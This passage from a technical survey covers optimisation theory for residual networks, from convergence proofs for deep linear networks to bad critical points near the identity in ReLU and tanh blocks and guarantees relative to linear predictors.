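Their proof tracks the network's predictions instead of its weights. To a good approximation, each step multiplies the prediction error by I − ηP, where P is a sum of one positive semidefinite matrix per layer. A product of wide random matrices nearly preserves lengths, so P starts out well conditioned, and they show it stays that way during training. The error therefore shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step.

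With random Gaussian input and output maps, Zou and colleagues need a width of only about r·k·κ², again up to logarithms. For 100 layers, ten uncorrelated inputs and ten outputs, Du and Hu's formula for plain networks gives 10,000 and this one gives 100, each times an unspecified constant. Width helps because the ratio in Zou and colleagues' condition grows in proportion to the width, while the initial error grows only as its square root. In their experiments, the residual networks converged about equally fast at every depth, while the plain ones slowed down with depth. Both formulas give sufficient widths, so the gap between them doesn't prove that plain networks need the extra width. The smaller sufficient width is still one of the few provable advantages of the residual form in linear networks, and it comes from the initialisation.

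Du and Hu go too far in concluding from their theorem and Shamir's that "wide layers are necessary for optimizing deep models". Shamir's lower bound is for width one and particular initialisations, and Wu and colleagues obtain polynomial-time convergence with layers no wider than the input.

### Where the shortcuts go

All the residual networks so far have a shortcut around every layer. *ANCRe* asks what happens if a three-layer linear network has only one shortcut and its position changes. It compares two networks:

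- A shortcut around the first layer gives W₃W₂(W₁ + I).
- A shortcut around the first two layers gives W₃(W₂W₁ + I).

With the longer shortcut, gradient flow converges exponentially fast from any sufficiently small initialisation, but with the shorter one, the loss falls no faster than order 1/t² from some small initialisations. For ℓ layers with a shortcut around only the first layer, the corresponding bound is t^(−(ℓ−1)/(ℓ−2)), which approaches 1/t as depth increases. A shortcut around all but the last layer still gives exponential convergence.

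The reason is the number of near-zero layers outside the shortcut. The longer shortcut leaves only W₃ outside, and the input to W₃ has passed through a map close to the identity. This initialisation is nearly the one that Wu and colleagues use. The shorter shortcut leaves both W₂ and W₃ outside, so the network starts next to a saddle.

Exactly the slow rate occurs in a direction where the target is zero. If W₁ is zero and the other two layers both have the entry w in that direction, the loss is ½w⁴ and gradient flow gives dw/dt = −w³. So w² shrinks like 1/(2t), and the loss like 1/(8t²). With the longer shortcut, the loss is close to ½w₃², and w₃ shrinks exponentially.

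The exponential gap is real, but it compares a bound for some small initialisations with a guarantee for all of them. It also concerns networks with a single shortcut. For the standard layout, which has a shortcut around every layer, the evidence is an experiment in which a three-layer network trained faster than it did with no shortcuts but slower than it did with the best single shortcut. In four-layer networks, adding a second shortcut helped only in some positions.

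### Recent results on depth and random starts

*Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization* (2025) extends convergence results for random starts to products of four matrices. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) argues that depth can also be an advantage. It describes training as ordinary regression with a preconditioner, a matrix built from the layers that rescales the gradient. This advantage is compatible with Shamir's result, which depends on a path that has to pass through zero.

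Zhang and Peyré study blocks that are closer to those in real residual networks, with two trained matrices in each block, x + VUᵀx/(Sn), where S is the number of blocks and n is their width. The loss has a saddle point where every weight is zero. Initial weights spread across all directions avoid it, and the conservation law used in the zero-output-layer proof then keeps each block well conditioned.

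The loss falls exponentially, at a rate that need not shrink with depth, if the spectral norm of VUᵀ/n stays below some fixed B < S in every block throughout training. This bound keeps the corrections in Hardt and Ma's near-identity region with τ = B/S, and the rate contains the same factor as (2.3), here (1 − B/S)^(2S−2). Zhang and Peyré must assume the bound because the loss depends only on the final output and the conservation law does not control the products of the blocks.

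## Why does the argument fail once layers are nonlinear?

The convergence results above are all about linear layers. Real residual blocks have a nonlinearity inside, and Hardt and Ma also study the block

x + V ReLU(Ux + s)

where U and V are weight matrices and s is a vector of biases, constants that the block adds to its hidden units before the ReLU. For networks of such blocks, they proved that good solutions exist, as Theorem 2.1 does for linear layers. They left the counterpart of Theorem 2.2, that no bad critical points lie near the identity, as a conjecture. Taken literally, the conjecture is false, and networks with a single hidden unit are enough to show it.

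### ReLU blocks can fit any labels

Hardt and Ma's Theorem 3.2 assumes n training examples in r classes, where every input has length 1 and any two inputs are at least some fixed distance apart. Under these assumptions, there is a residual network that labels every example correctly, with a number of weights proportional to n log n + r². The labels can be arbitrary, even random, so the theorem does not guarantee accuracy on new data.

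The construction relies on a hidden unit that responds to one example only. Suppose a block receives one example at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). A unit with weights (1, 0) and bias −½ outputs ½ for the first example and 0 for the second. If the matching column of V is twice the displacement from (1, 0) to some point β, the block moves the first example to β and leaves the second where it is. The same trick works whenever the examples have length close to 1 and are far enough apart, because the inner product of two such vectors is clearly below 1. The whole network then works as follows:

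1. Multiply every input by a random matrix that reduces it to k numbers, with k proportional to log n. With high probability, a random projection of this size keeps all the examples apart.
2. Choose r random unit vectors in the k-dimensional space as stand-in labels, one for each class.
3. Give each block k hidden units, so that it moves k examples to their stand-in labels and leaves the rest alone. After n/k blocks, every example has arrived.
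4. Add a last layer that turns the stand-in labels into the real ones.

A block in step 3 has 2k² weights, so the n/k blocks have about 2nk between them, which is where the n log n comes from. (The printed proof drops a factor of ½ from an inner product. Doubling the required squared distance between examples repairs it.)

These blocks are not close to the identity, because each one moves its k examples the whole way in a single step. With many more layers, the blocks can be much closer to the identity. Li and colleagues adapted the construction to get their near-zero solutions for very deep ReLU networks. For a fixed dataset, the weights in these solutions shrink like one over the square root of the depth, so the product of U and V shrinks like one over the depth, the same rate as in Theorem 2.1. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues,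 2026) extends the construction to the cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero only as the network's outputs grow without limit.

### The conjecture and what the linear proof relies on

Hardt and Ma conjecture that a result analogous to Theorem 2.2 holds when each residual block has a single ReLU, and they see "no fundamental obstacle" to one. They do not state the conjecture exactly, but the most direct translation is that any critical point is a global minimum if U, V and s are small enough in every block. Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, describes the extension to nonlinear networks as a major open problem.

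The proof of Theorem 2.2 uses three properties of linear layers:

- The Jacobian of a layer, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, is the same at every input. One error matrix D therefore describes the errors on all inputs.
- Each layer has a single weight matrix, so no other weight in the same layer multiplies its gradient.
- A small change in the weights can turn a layer into any nearby linear map, so every useful change is available.

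A ReLU block has none of these properties.

### Errors on different inputs can cancel

In a linear network with one weight per layer, the error on input x is Dx, where D is the difference between the network's slope and the target's. Each input's contribution to a weight's gradient is proportional to Dx², which has the same sign for every input, so the contributions can't cancel. In a ReLU network, the error need not be a fixed multiple of x, so contributions from different inputs can cancel.

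Suppose the block x + v ReLU(ux + s), with one hidden unit, is trained on three examples with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and targets 1.2, 2 and 3.4. If s = 0 and u = v ≈ 0.316, then vu = 0.1 and the block computes 1.1x on these inputs.

| Input | Target | Output of 1.1x | Error | Output of x + 0.4 ReLU(x − 2) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
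| 3 | 3.4 | 3.3 | −0.1 | 3.4 | 0 |

With the weights that give 1.1x, the hidden unit is on for all three inputs, so each gradient is a linear combination of the sum of the errors and the sum of the errors times the inputs. Both sums are zero (the second is −0.1 + 0.4 − 0.3), so all three gradients are zero.

The point is also a local minimum. Small changes to the weights leave the unit on for every input, so the block still computes a straight line, and 1.1x is the least-squares line through the data. Its squared errors add up to 0.06, while those of the bent function in the last two columns add up to 0.04, so the local minimum is spurious. The unit has to switch off for the first input before the block can compute the better function, and the gradient at 1.1x contains no information about the error once the unit is off.

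The spurious minimum can occur even when the block is close to the identity. The targets exceed the inputs by 0.2, 0 and 0.4. If these gaps shrink by a factor of 100, the corrections shrink by the same factor, the weights can shrink by a factor of 10, and the spurious minimum remains. So however small the allowed region is, the loss on some dataset has a spurious local minimum inside it.

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, prove a much more general version for plain ReLU networks. For any local minimum of the training loss for a linear model whose rank is no larger than the width of the network's narrowest layer, the network has a local minimum at which it computes the same function on the training data. Their construction gives the hidden units biases large enough to keep them all active. They also tested this on CIFAR-10 by initialising a plain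 fully connected network to imitate a trained linear classifier with a loss of 1.57. The loss was still 1.57 after training, whereas the same network reached 0.006 from an ordinary random start.

### Two weight matrices make zero weights a critical point

A linear block with two matrices, x + VUx, already has a bad critical point where both are zero. The ReLU does not remove it. Let the inputs be positive numbers with an average square of 1, let the target be 2x, and drop the bias, so the block is x + v ReLU(ux). There are two cases:

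- If u is positive, the unit is on for every input. The block computes (1 + vu)x, and the loss is (vu − 1)².
- If u is zero or negative, the unit is off for every input. The block computes x, and the loss is 1.

The block reaches the lowest possible loss, zero, whenever u is positive and vu = 1. At u = v = 0 the loss is 1, and the gradient is zero because the correction v ReLU(ux) is never larger than |vu|x, which is second order in the weights. This point is a saddle, since the loss falls to 0.98 at u = v = 0.1 and rises to 1.02 at u = 0.1, v = −0.1.

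A single block needs a large correction to compute 2x, but 100 blocks can each multiply their input by 2^0.01 ≈ 1.007, which takes only u = v ≈ 0.083. So the region where no weight exceeds 0.1 in magnitude contains a global minimum, but it also has a bad critical point at its centre, where every correction is zero. In the linear theorem, a bad critical point must have at least one correction of norm 1 or more.

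The small random weights that Hardt and Ma used in their experiments avoid this exact point, and random starts near a strict saddle usually escape it. This example alone therefore does little harm to training, but it is still a counterexample to the claim about critical points.

### Switched-off units leave the loss flat

At any negative u, the unit is off for every positive input, and it stays off after any small enough change to u or v. The loss is exactly 1 at all these nearby points, so the point is a local minimum, and it is spurious because the lowest loss is zero. This example needs all the inputs to be positive, because if both x and −x occur in the data, the unit is on for one of them unless u is zero.

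A small negative bias removes that restriction. Take a network of any depth made of Hardt and Ma's blocks, and suppose that no input is longer than B. Set every U and V to zero and every bias to −δ, where δ is a small positive number. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Every hidden unit computes ReLU(−δ) = 0, so each block returns its input and the network computes the identity.
2. Change each row of every U by a vector shorter than δ/(2B), and each bias by less than δ/2. In the first block, the weights contribute less than δ/2 to a unit's input and the bias is still below −δ/2, so the total is negative and the unit stays off.
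3. The first block therefore still returns x exactly, whatever V is. The second block receives the same x, and its units stay off for the same reason. This continues through the whole network.
4. The network computes the identity everywhere in this neighbourhood, so the loss is constant there. The point is a local minimum, and a spurious one unless the identity happens to be the best function that the network can compute.

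Since δ can be as small as we like, such points exist arbitrarily close to zero weights, and gradient descent that starts at one of them never moves. The argument works for any loss function and any bounded data, including any finite training set.

Versions of this argument have been published for plain networks. *Depth with nonlinearity creates no bad local minima in ResNets* (Kawaguchi and Bengio, 2018) gives it for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Kawaguchi and Bengio add that any unfavourable pattern of on and off units can cause the same problem, because small changes to the weights usually don't change the pattern. Goldblum and colleagues describe a point where all units are off as "trivially a local minimum". The residual version is slightly worse for the conjecture, because the bad points cluster around the setting that was supposed to be safe.

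These minima occupy a nonzero volume of the weight space, but a random start seldom lands in one where every unit is off. Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and u and s are drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero. A unit is off for every input if s is below −|u|, which has probability ¼, so a layer of ten such units is completely off with probability (¼)^10, about one in a million. If only some units are off, the layer behaves like a narrower one. Dead units are rarer still with more input dimensions, because the bias then has to outweigh more weights.

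Switching to a leaky ReLU can remove bad minima caused by inactive units, but not the one in the three-point example above. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope, such as 0.01, instead of setting them to zero, so no unit is ever fully off. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) studies classification with one hidden layer and the hinge loss, which is zero for confidently correct answers. In that setting, ReLU networks have suboptimal local minima exactly when some example switches on none of the hidden units, which cannot happen with leaky ReLUs. In the three-point example, however, the unit is on for all three inputs, so the bad minimum is unchanged. With a slope of 0.01, the bent function has a total squared error of about 0.042, still below the 0.06 at that minimum. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*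 (2019) proves that plain networks with ReLU, leaky ReLU and several similar activations have suboptimal local minima for almost any dataset.

### What remains of the conjecture

Because of the saddle at zero weights, not every critical point near the identity is a global minimum. The switched-off units also rule out the weaker claim that every local minimum there is global, since Hardt and Ma's block includes the bias s. For linear networks with unrestricted weights, Kawaguchi proved only that every local minimum is global.

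Other weaker statements still hold, including guarantees that compare the network with the best linear predictor instead of the global minimum. Shamir proved such a guarantee for one residual block followed by a trained output layer, Kawaguchi and Bengio extended it to several outputs, and Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2019), in *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?*, gave a near-identity version for many blocks. The switched-off network is consistent with these guarantees. If it had a trained output layer, that layer would receive the raw inputs and could reach the best linear predictor, but a local search could not improve on it.

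Another option is to restrict the network and the data. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, prove that adding a learned linear shortcut to certain shallow ReLU networks without biases removes the spurious minima that have non-negative output weights. One could also set aside the landscape and ask only where gradient descent goes from a typical starting point. The last way to weaken the theorem is to keep Hardt and Ma's conclusion word for word but change the definition of a critical point.

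### Smooth maps as products of gentle layers

In their paper on smooth functions, Bartlett and colleagues drop the weights and treat each layer h_i as an arbitrary function. They measure its distance from the identity by the Lipschitz constant of h_i(x) − x, the largest ratio between the change in that function's output and the change in its input. The layer is near the identity if this constant is below 1. For a linear layer h_i(x) = (I + A)x, the constant is the spectral norm of A, so the definition agrees with the one for linear networks. Adding a constant to a layer's output does not affect the measure, because it leaves the differences between outputs unchanged.

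Their first theorem extends Theorem 2.1. Let h be an invertible map from d-dimensional space to itself, and consider inputs in a ball around the origin. Suppose the derivative of h changes at a bounded rate, the inverse of h has a finite Lipschitz constant, and the determinant of the derivative is positive at some point. Then for any number m of layers, h is exactly a composition of m functions whose corrections have Lipschitz constants of order (log m)/m.

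The construction uses magnification. Near any point, a smooth map looks almost linear if one zooms in far enough. Bartlett and colleagues first use Theorem 2.1 to factor out the linear part, which leaves a map with h(0) = 0 and a derivative at zero equal to the identity. They then define

g_a(x) = h(ax)/a

which is h seen at a magnification of 1/a. As a shrinks to zero, g_a approaches the identity, and at a = 1 it is h. Each layer zooms out slightly, undoing one g_a and applying the next.

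For example, let h(x) = e^x − 1 for x between −1 and 1. Its slope ranges from 0.37 to 2.72, so it is far from the identity. Take ten layers, with a = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. The layer that turns g_0.3 into g_0.4 has slope e^(0.4x)/e^(0.3x) = e^(0.1x) at the point g_0.3(x), and the same calculation gives e^(0.1x) for every other layer. All the slopes lie between 0.905 and 1.105, so no correction has a Lipschitz constant above 0.106.

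In this example the corrections shrink like 1/m as layers are added. The general proof can only increase *a* by a small fixed fraction at each layer, starting from about 1/m, and the extra layers needed to reach 1 add the logarithm. The result gives the functions the layers should compute. A block with enough hidden units can approximate each of them as closely as desired, but the theorem doesn't limit how many units that takes.

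### No bad critical points when layers are functions

The second theorem (Theorem 4 in the paper) extends Theorem 2.2. The loss is half the expected squared error, and h* is the best possible prediction for each input, which is the average label given that input. A function-space derivative measures how the loss changes when one whole layer function h_i changes to h_i + tΔ, for a small number t and any function Δ. The theorem assumes that each correction has a Lipschitz constant of at most ε, with ε below 1. For every layer, there is then a Δ of size 1 along which the loss falls at a rate of at least

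(1 − ε)^(m−1) × (excess loss) / ‖h − h*‖

where the norm of a function is the largest ratio of the length of its output to the length of its input. If the derivatives for all the layers are zero, or even those for a single layer, the excess loss must be zero.

The proof follows the linear one closely:

1. A layer whose correction has a Lipschitz constant below 1 is invertible, for the same reason as a linear layer near the identity, and so are its derivatives.
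2. The network computes h(x) and should compute h*(x), so the ideal change in its output at x is a small multiple of h*(x) − h(x).
3. Pass that desired change back through the later layers by inverting their derivatives at x. The result is the change that layer i would have to make for this input.
4. Since the earlier layers are invertible, different inputs reach layer i as different vectors. A single function Δ can therefore make the right change for every input at once.
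5. To first order, the whole network moves towards h*, so the loss falls. The bounds on the inverses give the factor (1 − ε)^(m−1).

Step 4 relies on invertibility, where the linear case relied on a single Jacobian. Δ can treat each input separately, so the errors on different inputs can no longer cancel. In the three-point example, the function-space derivative is not zero at 1.1x, because a function Δ that adds 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 at the inputs 1, 2 and 3 would remove all the errors. But the one hidden unit, which is on for all three inputs, can add only straight lines, so it cannot make this change.

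The theorem requires the network to be correct already at the zero input, because otherwise the norm of h − h* is infinite. Bartlett and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when only relative positions matter, as in learning a representation. If h* is not a composition of near-identity layers, the region contains no critical points, as in the linear case when the target has a negative determinant.

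The guaranteed slope also weakens with depth, unlike in a linear network whose corrections shrink like 1/ℓ. The factorisation theorem bounds ε by B ln(2m)/(m − 1), where the constant B depends on h. If ε is as large as this bound, then (1 − ε)^(m−1) is roughly (2m)^(−B), which is about 0.000025 for B = 2 and m = 100 layers.

### The trouble is inside a layer

Bartlett and colleagues then reintroduce the weights and show that the result fails. They consider blocks of a fixed size, x + A tanh(Bx). Because tanh is smooth, the kink in the ReLU cannot explain the failure. For any such network that does not compute the identity, their Theorem 6 gives a data distribution on which that network is a global minimum with zero loss, while the network with zero weights is a critical point with a higher loss. The zero-weight network's layers are at least as close to the identity as those of the zero-loss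 network. The theorem holds for any depth, width and number of hidden units.

Bartlett and colleagues' proof assumes that the inputs average to zero, but the argument for the linear block x + VUx also applies to tanh and shows that the gradient at zero weights vanishes on any data. They call this point a saddle, which is true whenever the missing correction y − x is correlated with the input. The first change in the loss is then of second order, and flipping the sign of every A flips the sign of that change, so the loss can either rise or fall near the point.

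The symmetry of tanh also gives an intuitive reason to expect bad critical points in other networks. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), changing the sign of both A and B leaves the block's function unchanged, so every perfect setting of the weights has a mirror image that is also perfect. The loss must rise along any path between the two, and the highest point on the path that climbs least is a bad critical point, like a mountain pass between two valleys. The saddle of the earlier loss (1 − w₁w₂)² is a pass of this kind. A linear layer with one matrix has no such mirror image, because each function it can compute corresponds to exactly one weight matrix.

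The two theorems differ only in which changes to a layer they allow. When each layer can change freely as a function, composing near-identity layers creates no bad critical points, however many there are and however nonlinear they are. Bad critical points appear when a layer can change only through its few weights, which may be unable to produce the change its function needs. All the bad points in this section occur even in a network with a single block, so they do not depend on interaction between layers.

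Theorem 4 gives a useful Δ for every layer, so at a bad critical point near the identity, no layer's weights can produce its useful Δ to first order. If even one layer's weights could, the gradient would not be zero. At zero weights, all the blocks fail in this way because they have the same defect.

Yun and colleagues point out that results about function spaces do not carry over to parameter spaces, and Theorem 6 proves this directly. Bartlett and colleagues still argue that interactions between layers cannot cause gradient descent to get stuck as long as every layer stays near the identity. That is a fair reading of Theorem 4, although gradient descent on a fixed-size network can still get stuck because of its parameterisation.

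They suggest letting layers grow. A layer with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on bounded inputs, so if training can keep adding units, it can approximate any downhill Δ. Every critical point that meets the Lipschitz condition is then a global minimum. In the example with target 2x and positive inputs, suppose the existing unit is stuck at u = −0.01. Adding a second unit with input weight 1 and output weight 0 doesn't change the block's function, but the slope of the loss in the new output weight is −2, so gradient descent starts to move again.

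## What has been proved about the critical points of nonlinear residual networks?

Nonlinear residual networks can have bad critical points arbitrarily close to the identity, so no theorem can guarantee that every critical point there is a global minimum. Researchers have had more success proving weaker results. Some compare local minima with the best linear predictor, the linear function of the input with the lowest loss. Others still concern global minima, but only for networks with one hidden layer and a single skip connection from the input to the output.

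### One residual unit does no worse than a linear model

Shamir considers a network with a single output,

wᵀ(x + V f(x))

where f is any function with weights of its own, such as a deep ReLU network. Training adjusts w, V and the weights inside f. If the loss is smooth and convex in the network's output, as squared error and the logistic loss are, every local minimum has a loss no higher than that of the best linear predictor. The theorem assumes nothing about the data and almost nothing about f.

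For each example, let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output. With the loss ½(output − label)², g is simply the error. At a critical point where w is not zero, the proof takes four steps:

1. The gradient for w is the average of g(x + Vf(x)), so this average is zero.
2. The gradient for V is w times the average of g f(x)ᵀ. Since w is not zero, the average of g f(x) must be.
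3. Combining these two facts leaves the average of g x equal to zero.
4. A convex loss lies above its tangents. So for any linear predictor tᵀx, the network's loss exceeds the predictor's by at most the average of g times the difference between their outputs. Steps 1 and 3 make that average zero.

If w is zero, the network outputs zero for every input, and changing V alone has no effect. Changing w and V together adds a term to the output equal to the product of the two changes. If the average of g f(x) is not zero, some choice of signs for the two changes makes this term lower the loss, so the point is a strict saddle, not a local minimum. If the average is zero, steps 3 and 4 apply as before.

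The guarantee is weak, since anyone can find the best linear predictor directly. In Goldblum and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, an ordinary network reached a far lower loss than a linear classifier. The theorem does show, however, that adding a complicated nonlinear unit to a linear model does not create local minima worse than the linear model.

Shamir also bounds the gradient from below when w is not zero. For any linear predictor with weights w*,

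‖gradient‖ ≥ (network's loss − predictor's loss) / √(2‖w‖² + ‖w*‖²(2 + ‖V‖²/‖w‖²))

This resembles the gradient-dominance inequality, with a linear predictor in place of the global minimum. The bound weakens as V grows or w shrinks. The loss ½(w(1 + εv) − 1)², where all quantities are scalars and f(x) = εx, shows that this effect is real. At w = 0 and v = −1/ε, the gradient is zero and the loss is ½, although a linear predictor reaches 0. This point is a strict saddle with curvatures ε and −ε. With ε = 0.001, it lies at v = −1,000 and is almost flat, so an algorithm that stops when the gradient and the negative curvature are both small could stop there.

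A penalty on large weights would keep training away from such distant points, but it can create new local minima. Shamir plots the loss (w(1 + v) − 1)² + ¼(w² + v²), which has a spurious local minimum near w = −1, v = −1.6. The loss there is about 1.05, higher than the loss of 1 at zero weights. The global minimum is about 0.15, and a linear predictor with the same penalty gets 0.2.

Shamir proves a result about training for a slightly different network, wᵀx + vᵀf(x), in which the skip connection goes straight to the output. After T steps of stochastic gradient descent within a bounded region, with high probability at least one of the networks visited has a loss at most order 1/√T above that of the best linear predictor in that region. Whatever features f produces at each step, the loss is convex in w and v, so a standard result on online learning guarantees that w and v do nearly as well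 on average as any fixed choice, including those with v = 0, which are the linear predictors.

### The exact loss at a local minimum

Shamir left open the case of networks with several outputs. This case is harder because the output layer is a matrix W, which can lose rank without being zero, so the network's output need not vanish when W is rank-deficient.

Kawaguchi and Bengio solve this by perturbing V. If W lacks full rank, some direction u satisfies Wu = 0. Adding a small matrix uνᵀ to V doesn't change the output, so the new point is still a local minimum with the same loss. The gradient for W is therefore zero at both points, and subtracting one condition from the other gives the missing equation, that the average of g f(x) is zero. The proof assumes that the loss is convex and differentiable, and that the outputs outnumber neither the inputs nor the features in f(x).

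Their conclusion is also stronger. The loss at a local minimum equals the lowest loss that any linear predictor can reach using both x and f(x), with the weights inside f held fixed. The network there therefore has a lower loss than the best linear predictor on x alone whenever adding f(x) as an input improves the linear fit.

The theorem guarantees that the network makes the best linear use of its features, but not that training finds good features, as the three-point example from the previous section shows. If a trained output weight follows the block, the point where the block computes 1.1x is still a local minimum, with a total squared error of 0.06. At any local minimum where the unit is on for the third input alone, the theorem gives a total squared error of 0.032.

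### The advantage over a plain network

Yun and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, give a dataset on which a plain network cannot match this guarantee with anything to spare. The inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the targets are −ρ, 1 − ρ, 2 + ρ, 3 − ρ, 4 + ρ and 5 + ρ, where ρ is a positive constant. The best straight line has a mean squared error of 8ρ²/15. They compare two networks with one ReLU unit σ each:

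- The plain network computes w₂σ(w₁x + b₁) + b₂.
- The residual network computes w(x + vσ(ux + b)) + c.

If ρ is at most √(5/4) ≈ 1.118, every local minimum of the plain network has an error of at least 8ρ²/15, while the residual network has a local minimum with a lower error. For ρ = 1, the straight line has an error of 0.533. The residual network that Yun and colleagues construct has an error of 0.518, and adjusting its v lowers this to 0.509.

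The gap is small and comes from what the networks can represent, since a single ReLU unit without a shortcut is always flat on one side. The proof bounds the plain network's error at every setting of its weights, so even its global minimum fits no better than a straight line. A plain network with more hidden units would not have this limitation.

### Why the proof doesn't extend block by block

The function f can be arbitrarily deep, so it may seem that the single-unit theorems already cover deep residual networks. But a network with two blocks computes

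x + V₁φ₁(x) + V₂φ₂(U₂(x + V₁φ₁(x)))

and then applies the output layer. V₁ appears twice, once outside the second block and once inside it. Changing V₁ therefore also changes the input of the second block, which the one-unit proof does not allow for.

Shamir shows that the output of the last block supports a better linear fit than its input does, but this result does not extend by induction to show that each block improves on the one before. Yun and colleagues give a counterexample with three data points and two blocks, in which the first block computes x + σ(x − 2) and the second computes h − 4σ(h − 3.5).

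| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Error of the best straight-line fit to the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 3 | 2 | |
| Input | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.3205 |
| After block 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.3810 |
| After block 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The network fits the data perfectly, so this is a global minimum. Yet the first block raises the error of the linear fit from 0.3205 to 0.3810, because it moves the third point further from its target. The second block then folds that point back. A proof therefore can't rely on showing that the error never increases from one block to the next.

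### Many blocks, under two coverage conditions

Yun and colleagues avoid induction by looking for a direction that the later blocks ignore. In their network, the first block adds V₁φ₁(x), and each later block adds V_lφ_l(U_l h) to its input h, where φ_l can be any network that is differentiable almost everywhere. The rows of U_l are the directions that block l reads. The output is a single number, wᵀh, computed from the last block's output. Their theorem has two conditions on a critical point:

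- **Representation coverage.** The average of ℓ″hhᵀ has full rank, where h is the last block's output and ℓ″ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. Roughly, the outputs of the last block must vary in every direction.
- **Parameter coverage.** The rows of U₂, U₃ and so on, taken together, do not span the whole space. (Despite the name, this requires the parameters *not* to cover everything.)

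If the loss is also twice differentiable at such a critical point, then either the loss there is no higher than that of the best linear predictor, or the point is a strict saddle, meaning that the second derivative is negative in some direction.

The proof splits on whether w lies in the span of the rows:

1. Suppose it does not. The gradient for V_l is w times the average of gφ_lᵀ, plus terms whose columns all lie in the span. The total is zero, and w points partly outside the span, so the average of gφ_l must be zero for every block. Removing the blocks one at a time from the gradient condition for w leaves the average of g x equal to zero, and Shamir's step 4 finishes the argument.
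2. Suppose w does lie in the span. Then some direction α is perpendicular to w and to every row. Block l can write its features along α without any effect on later blocks or on the output. Tilting w slightly towards α or away from it then changes the output by a product of two small changes. As in Shamir's case w = 0, this lowers the loss unless the average of gφ_l is zero.

The theorem does not seem to need representation coverage, which Yun and colleagues use to choose the best size for the tilt. A change along α does not by itself increase the loss, so it can be much larger than the tilt. The resulting decrease in loss then exceeds the increase from tilting w, whatever the rank.

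The parameter coverage condition cannot simply be dropped. A network of two linear blocks with scalar weights, whose output is w(1 + v₂u₂)(1 + v₁u₁)x, gives a counterexample. If w, 1 + v₂u₂ and 1 + v₁u₁ are all zero, every first and second derivative of the output vanishes, so no direction has negative curvature. The network outputs zero, which is worse than the best linear predictor whenever the input and the target are correlated. The condition fails here because u₂ is not zero and therefore spans the one-dimensional space. Yun and colleagues conjecture that critical points are also good when the rows span the space, but this example shows that the conjecture needs a further condition.

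The condition is also hard to meet in practice. It holds automatically if the U matrices of the later blocks have fewer rows in total than the space has dimensions. With one hidden unit per block, for example, this allows a depth of up to the input dimension. But if U₂ has full rank and as many rows as the space has dimensions, its rows span the whole space, and the theorem does not apply even to a two-block network.

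### A bound near the identity

Yun and colleagues also prove a bound that needs neither coverage condition. Suppose each of ℓ blocks adds a correction with Lipschitz constant at most ρ that is zero at the zero input. Suppose too that the loss is convex in the output and its slope never exceeds μ. (The logistic loss has μ = 1, but squared error has no such limit.) Then every critical point satisfies

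loss ≤ linear loss + μ ‖t‖ E‖x‖ ((1 + ρ)^ℓ − 1)

where t holds the weights of the best linear predictor and E‖x‖ is the average length of an input. The last factor is the only part that depends on the blocks.

| Blocks | ρ = 1/ℓ | ρ = 1/(10ℓ) | ρ = 1/ℓ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.594 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 1.705 | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| Limit | 1.718 | 0.105 | 0 |

For ρ = 1/ℓ, the factor stays below e − 1 ≈ 1.718 at any depth, and Yun and colleagues emphasise this independence of network size. But the bound is trivial when the factor is 1 or more. The loss is convex in w when the blocks are fixed, so at a critical point w is the best output layer for the features it receives. The network's loss is therefore no higher than it would be with w = 0, where the output is zero everywhere. That loss exceeds the best linear predictor's by at most μ‖t‖E‖x‖, which is the same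 bound with a factor of 1. The result is informative only if the corrections are small enough that ρ is below about 0.69/ℓ.

The proof uses only the gradient for w, so the bound holds even if the blocks are random and untrained. It limits how much worse near-identity blocks can make a linear model, but gives no reason to expect an improvement. If every correction is zero, as at the bad critical point in Bartlett and colleagues' tanh counterexample, the factor is zero and the bound reduces to the linear loss.

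The same paper also addresses performance on new data by bounding the Rademacher complexity of ReLU residual networks, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. If the Frobenius norms of the two weight matrices in each block are at most 1/√ℓ, then at any depth the bound is at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the bound for a linear model. Plain networks can also have a size-independent bound of this type, but only if their weights are so small that the output is close to zero.

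### Spurious minima in two-layer ReLU networks

All the guarantees so far only compare the network's loss with that of a linear predictor. To get exact results, theorists have turned to networks with one hidden layer, often in a teacher-student setting, where a fixed teacher network generates the labels and a student network is trained to match it. If the student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher, the lowest possible loss is zero, so any local minimum with a positive loss is spurious.

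According to Zimmermann and colleagues, Safran and Shamir proved in 2018 that local minima that are not global exist for Gaussian inputs and teachers with at least six hidden units, even when the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular to one another. They used gradient descent to find a candidate point, then checked by computer that the gradient there was tiny, the curvature was positive in every direction and the third derivatives were not too large. Together, these conditions guarantee that a true local minimum lies nearby. Later work showed that extra width turns some, but not all, of these minima into saddles.

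Other work changes the architecture. In 2018, Liang and colleagues proved that adding one neuron with an exponential activation and a penalty on its weights removes the bad local minima for suitable classification losses. In a related paper, Liang and colleagues added a small shortcut network to a deep one and showed that every local minimum classifies the training data perfectly. Shamir points out that the result needs strong assumptions, such as linearly separable data, and does not cover standard ReLU networks.

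### A linear skip removes the minima

Zimmermann and colleagues use a simpler addition, a learned linear term. Their network computes

b·x + s₁σ(w₁·x) + … + s_nσ(w_n·x)

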